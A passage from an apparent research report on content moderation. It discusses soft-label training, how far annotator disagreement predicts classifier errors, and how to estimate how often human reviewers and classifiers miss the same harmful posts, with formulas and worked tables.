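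The gain was smaller on sexist comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well the models' uncertainty identified contested comments and found an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.67 across all training targets. Training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised the AUROC by at most 0.04. It usually brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments, but further from them on unanimous ones. Much of the improvement on contested comments may therefore come from models becoming less certain about all comments.

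Developers can also train a language model to express uncertainty. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1, to give a label, a reason for it and a confidence score. The first stage emphasizes the label on texts where annotators agreed and the reason on texts where they disagreed. In the second stage, the model produces several answers for each text, and training rewards it for giving good reasons and for confidence that matches the annotators' votes.

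For offensive posts from Multi-Domain Agreement, the average gap between Qwen-3's probabilities and the annotators' vote shares was 0.16, compared with 0.20 after ordinary training on majority labels. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.17 instead of 0.24. Accuracy was also one to two percentage points higher. On all three tasks, ordinary training pushed many probabilities close to 0 or 1, even though annotators disagreed.

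Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.75 and 0.72 between the two models' probabilities of "offensive" and the share of people who chose that label for each post, but these are not comparable with Falk and Lapesa's. A model could score well by giving 0.9 to every post that most people found offensive and 0.1 to every other post, without identifying which posts were contested.

The uncertainty learned on one task did not always transfer to another. After training on sarcasm, Qwen-3's correlation on offensive posts was 0.53, lower than its 0.58 with no extra training.

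A classifier trained on soft labels may share more of people's uncertainty and still be safer than one trained on majority labels. Suppose experts consider a kind of veiled threat harmful, but only 35 percent of annotators do. Panels of five, deciding by majority vote, will label about 24 percent of such posts "harmful". A classifier that reproduces its training labels will score a new post of this kind 0.24 if trained on majority labels and 0.35 if trained on soft labels. The imagined platform publishes everything below 0.30, so it would publish the threat under the first score and send it to a reviewer under the second. A reviewer who thinks like the annotators has only a 35 percent chance of catching the threat, but without review it would always be published.

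In this ideal case, the platform could get the same result from majority labels by lowering its cutoff to about 0.16. Real classifiers trained on majority labels may instead give a contested post nearly the same score as a clearly harmless one, in which case no cutoff can separate them.

Soft labels have drawbacks too. Falk and Lapesa found that models trained to reflect disagreement remained too uncertain about Reddit posts that people agreed on. A moderation platform with this problem would send reviewers more posts that are obviously harmless. Soft labels also can't help with the slur about fruit, because no annotator dissented.

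### Separating the causes in one study

Each existing experiment includes part of the necessary design. Pavlovic and colleagues combined new annotators with several training targets, but only for digits. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on majority votes, soft labels and individual annotators' labels, as did *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* for hate speech, but neither study had a new panel relabel the items. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP (2026)* notes that researchers have done little to check models' uncertainty against the distribution of annotators' votes.

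An investigator could combine these parts as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from posts that already have five votes each, and set aside 1,000 for testing. The sample must include unanimous posts. If it contained only contested ones, a new panel would tend to agree more than the old one simply because some of the original splits were due to chance.
2. Have five new annotators from the same pool label every training post under the same instructions. Collect 20 new votes on each test post, and ask experts to label the test posts with full context.
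3. Train the same type of classifier separately on the old majority labels, the new majority labels, the old soft labels and the new soft labels. Repeat each with several random seeds.
4. Rewrite about 200 of the longer test posts in fewer, plainer sentences. Ask experts to confirm that the meaning has not changed, then give the new versions to fresh annotators and to the classifiers.
5. Count each classifier's errors against the expert labels, and separately correlate its output entropy with the entropy of the 20 votes.

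Unlucky votes are a likely cause if replacing the old majority labels with the new ones changes the set of misclassified posts more than changing the random seed does. If the experts contradict both the new votes and the classifier, a shared misreading is more likely. The investigator can test this by correcting the labels of similar training posts and retraining the classifier.

Ambiguity is the best explanation when the new votes are split, the experts see more than one defensible reading, and the classifier remains uncertain whichever panel's labels it was trained on. If rewriting a post makes people agree and corrects the classifier's error, the original wording caused difficulty for both. If people agree after the rewrite but the classifier is still wrong, its error has another cause.

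## From shared difficulty to the chance that both checks miss

A platform needs to know how many harmful posts get past both people and the classifier, whatever makes those posts hard. It can't work this out from the two miss rates alone. Engineers who wanted backup software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same problem in the 1980s, and their solution also works for a person and a classifier.

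### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The argument for this method rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

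Six of the programs never failed, and another 17 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programs from different universities also failed together, so the students' shared classes cannot be the whole explanation.

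Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs were still on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Suppose half of the inputs have a difficulty of 0 and the other half have a difficulty of 0.2. A random program fails on 10 percent of inputs, so if failures were independent, two random programs would both fail on 1 percent. Instead, both fail on 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) of the harder half, which is 2 percent of all inputs. In general, the chance that both fail is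 the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

Different items may be hard for a person and for a classifier. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, where the difficulty of each input depends on the method. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, programs from the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming this without measuring it.

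### The joint-miss formula

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this theory to people who read breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. The same reasoning works for moderation. Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular harmful item, and let c be the chance that the classifier misses it. If the two decisions are independent for any given item, the chance that both miss it is h × c. Averaging over all harmful items gives the joint miss rate:

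joint miss rate = average of (h × c) = (average h × average c) + covariance of h and c

The last step is the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Covariance also equals the correlation between h and c multiplied by both their standard deviations.

Suppose 90 percent of harmful items are easy and 10 percent are hard.

| Harmful items | Share | People miss | Classifier misses | Both miss |
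|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 2.07% |

If the two checks missed items independently, the joint miss rate would be 5.8 percent × 8.6 percent, or 0.50 percent. The true rate is about four times as high, and nearly all of the joint misses occur on hard items. The standard deviations of h and c are 0.114 and 0.138, and their correlation is 1 because the same items are hard for both. Their covariance is therefore 0.0157, which accounts for the other 1.57 percentage points.

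The correlation would be lower if some items were hard only for people and others only for the classifier. The next table holds the miss rates fixed and varies only how many of the items that are hard for people are also hard for the classifier.

| Share of people's hard items that are also hard for the classifier | Correlation between h and c | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.11 | 0.32% |
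| 10% | 0 | 0.50% |
| 46% | 0.4 | 1.13% |
| 100% | 1 | 2.07% |

The first row shows the favorable pattern that Littlewood and Miller described, with fewer joint misses than independence predicts. With a correlation of 0.4, joint misses are more than twice as common as independence predicts.

The formula requires the two decisions to be independent for each item, which may not hold if the reviewer sees the classifier's score. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.03 may read the post less carefully. Strigini and colleagues doubted that X-ray readers would ignore the software's marks, so they also built a model with separate human miss rates for cases where the software succeeded and cases where it failed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, point out that computer aids can make decisions worse. They developed a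 way to detect such effects and applied it to the decisions of 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

Dividing items into two groups can also hide some of the overlap. A finished classifier normally gives the same post the same score every time, so if it misses 50 percent of the hard items, it misses the same half every time. Suppose people miss 60 percent of that half and 20 percent of the other half. They still miss 40 percent of hard items on average, but the joint miss rate rises from 2.07 to 3.07 percent.

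The formula also shows where a better classifier would help most. In the following table, people's miss rates stay at 2 percent for easy items and 40 percent for hard ones.

| Classifier | Misses on easy items | Misses on hard items | Average misses | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 50% | 8.6% | 2.07% |
| Improved on easy items | 0.4% | 50% | 5.4% | 2.01% |
| Improved on hard items | 4% | 25% | 6.1% | 1.07% |
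| Equally good on both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.58% |

The classifier in the last row has the highest average miss rate but the fewest joint misses, because it catches most of the posts that people miss. A platform that chose by average accuracy would pick the classifier improved on easy items, which barely reduces joint misses. Strigini and colleagues found the same pattern with illustrative figures for X-rays. Cutting the software's failures on easy cases by a factor of ten lowered the share of cancers missed only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1 percent.

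An attacker who learns which posts are hard can push the joint miss rate toward 20 percent by posting only those, even if neither check gets worse.

### Why published correlations do not fit the formula

The figure of 0.44 that Mickus and colleagues found on SNLI relates annotators' disagreement to the classifier's confidence in the gold label. Neither of these is a chance of missing a harmful item, so the figure can't be used in the formula as the correlation between h and c.

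A harmful post that 90 percent of people miss has the same minority share, 10 percent, as one that 10 percent miss. The classifier's score for a harmful post can fall from 0.90 to 0.40 without dropping low enough for the imagined platform to publish the post.

Most of the published correlations also include harmless items. Sarcastic but harmless posts could divide annotators and confuse the classifier, producing a strong correlation across the whole dataset. That would suggest that people and the classifier raise false alarms on the same posts, but whether people miss a harmful post could still be unrelated to whether the classifier misses it.

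Even a correlation between the right quantities isn't enough to calculate the joint miss rate, because the formula also uses their standard deviations. If both standard deviations in the example were half as large, with the same average miss rates, a correlation of 0.4 would give a joint miss rate of 0.66 percent instead of 1.13 percent. Many studies report Spearman correlations, which can't be converted into a covariance without further assumptions.

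### Error consistency in image recognition

Researchers who study vision have compared the errors of people and classifiers more directly. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

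Agreement is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and expected agreement is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Kappa is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both make errors on the same items.

In the example with easy and hard items, both checks are right on 87.7 percent of harmful items and wrong on 2.1 percent, so they agree on 89.7 percent. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 86.6 percent. Kappa is only about 0.23, even though joint misses are four times as common as they would be under independence. Both checks are right most of the time, so they would agree on most items anyway, and a large relative increase in joint misses adds little to their agreement.

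If the two miss rates are a and b, kappa can be converted back into a joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = ab + κ(a + b − 2ab) / 2

If two checks have miss rates of 5.8 and 8.6 percent and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.50 percent of the time. A kappa of just 0.07 between their misses would raise that to 0.97 percent, so an investigator should not assume that a low kappa is harmless.

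Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found a kappa of about 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa between two people was 0.33. Classifiers were much more consistent with one another, with a kappa of 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a brain-inspired network, and up to 0.79 between two classifiers on line drawings. If moderation models behave similarly, a second model would add less protection than an equally accurate person.

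More recent classifiers are closer to people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and blurred photographs. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets but still made different errors. In many cases, models trained on 10 to 1,000 times more data were more consistent with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of altered images for models trained on large web collections, reports kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45.

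These figures are uncertain. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that with 400 images, the 95 percent interval for kappa can be 0.2 wide. When they reanalyzed the 2021 data, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models, but many differences between models could have been due to chance. They recommend at least 1,000 items per comparison.

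Kappa also depends on accuracy. If one check never makes a mistake, kappa is 0 however often the other fails, and kappa can reach 1 only if both checks have the same error rate. With the miss rates in the example, the highest possible value is 0.79. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing items on which accuracy is about 75 percent, and no more than 90 percent. This works for comparing how people and models see, but a platform that made its test harder to meet those targets would no longer measure its actual joint miss rate.

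The image results show that people and classifiers can make largely different errors, but we can't use those results to estimate kappa for moderation. The images were deliberately unlike those most of the models had trained on, and the people in the 2021 experiments saw each one for only a fifth of a second. The correct answer was the name of an object, which is usually less open to dispute than whether a joke is a threat. Moderation classifiers also learn from people's judgments of similar posts, so they can pick up the same misreadings.

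### Parallel review and referral

The joint-miss formula applies to parallel review, in which a person and the classifier both check every post and the platform acts if either flags it as harmful. This is expensive, and it combines the false alarms of both checks. Platforms more often use referral, in which most posts get only one check. The classifier decides the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a reviewer, whose decision is final.

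If the classifier refers all the hard items in the example, reviewers will miss 40 percent of them, not the 5.8 percent they miss on average.

| Arrangement | Harmful items that get through |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.6% |
| Classifier refers a random 10% of items | 8.3% |
| Classifier refers all the hard items | 7.6% |
| People and classifier both check every item | 2.1% |

A manager who assumed that reviewers would miss 5.8 percent of the referred items would expect 4.2 percent of harmful items to get through, not 7.6 percent. Referring hard items is still better than referring the same number at random, because the classifier does even worse on them than people do. But the classifier still misses 4 percent of the easy items, and these misses account for nearly half of the harmful items that get through.

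The classifier may also be confidently wrong about some hard posts, such as coded slurs. Suppose it misses half of the hard items when it works alone. Under referral, it confidently passes half of those misses, or 2.5 percent of all harmful items, and refers all the other hard items. Reviewers miss 40 percent of the referred items, which adds 3 percentage points, and the classifier's misses on easy items add 3.6. The total is 9.1 percent of harmful items, more than with the classifier alone, because reviewers pass some posts that the classifier would have removed. Referral may still be worthwhile if reviewers save enough harmless posts from removal.

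A second reviewer would help with the referred posts. If the classifier refers every hard item and all of them are equally hard, two reviewers working separately would both miss 16 percent of them, and the share of harmful items that get through would fall from 7.6 to 5.2 percent. It would fall less if some of the hard items were harder than others, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Extra reviewers can't catch posts that the classifier confidently passes, so the platform also needs to check a random sample of those. When it decides which posts to refer, it should consider how harmful each possible mistake would be as well as the classifier's doubt, as Yadav's simulation showed.

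### Testing both checks directly

The most reliable way to find the joint miss rate is to give both checks the same harmful posts and count how many get past both. Experts first identify the harmful posts, with full context and without seeing either check's decision. Reviewers who did not label the training data then judge the posts without seeing the classifier's scores. The classifier must not have trained on these posts, and it should use the platform's actual cutoffs. For parallel review, a classifier miss is any harmful post that the classifier alone would not have acted on.

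With 2,000 harmful items and the miss rates in the example, the expected results are as follows.

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person catches** | 1,753 | 131 | 1,884 |
| **Person misses** | 75 | 41 | 116 |
| **Total** | 1,828 | 172 | 2,000 |

If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about 10 of the same items, and the count would usually fall between 4 and 16. A count of 41 would be strong evidence of overlap. The joint miss rate would be less certain, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 2.8 percent. With only 500 items, the investigator would expect about 10 joint misses, compared with 2 or 3 if the misses were independent, and the interval would be about twice as wide.

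If one post in 100 is harmful, finding 2,000 harmful posts through simple random sampling would take about 200,000 expert judgments. The investigator can reduce this number by sampling more heavily among posts with high scores and then weighting the results to match the platform's actual mix. The sample still has to include low-scoring posts, because a sample of only the posts that the reviewers or the classifier had caught would leave out those that both had missed. Weighting widens the interval, especially when a few low-scoring posts each represent thousands of others.

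The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard posts. In the X-ray example, Strigini and colleagues assumed that difficult cases made up 20 percent of a trial but 10 percent of ordinary practice. The share of cancers missed was 23.5 percent in the trial and 18.9 percent in practice, although the readers and the software were equally good in both. A moderation test made up mostly of borderline posts would overstate the joint miss rate in the same way.

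When resampling the posts to get a confidence interval, the investigator should keep the person's and the classifier's decisions on each post together. Near-copies of a post should also stay together, because 50 copies of the same coded insult provide little more evidence than one.

Finally, a separate panel can label the same posts so that the investigator can group them by annotator disagreement. The next table assumes that disagreement perfectly separates the easy posts from the hard ones.

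| Disagreement | Posts | Person misses | Classifier misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,800 | 36 | 72 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 2,000 | 116 | 172 | 41 | 10 |

Within each group, the number of joint misses is what independence would predict, so the difference between the groups accounts for all of the overlap. Real data would rarely be this clear. If 12 low-disagreement posts got past both checks instead of 1, for example, disagreement would not be identifying all the posts that are hard for both. The investigator should check those 12 posts first for coded slurs and other content that the panel, the reviewers and the classifier all misread.
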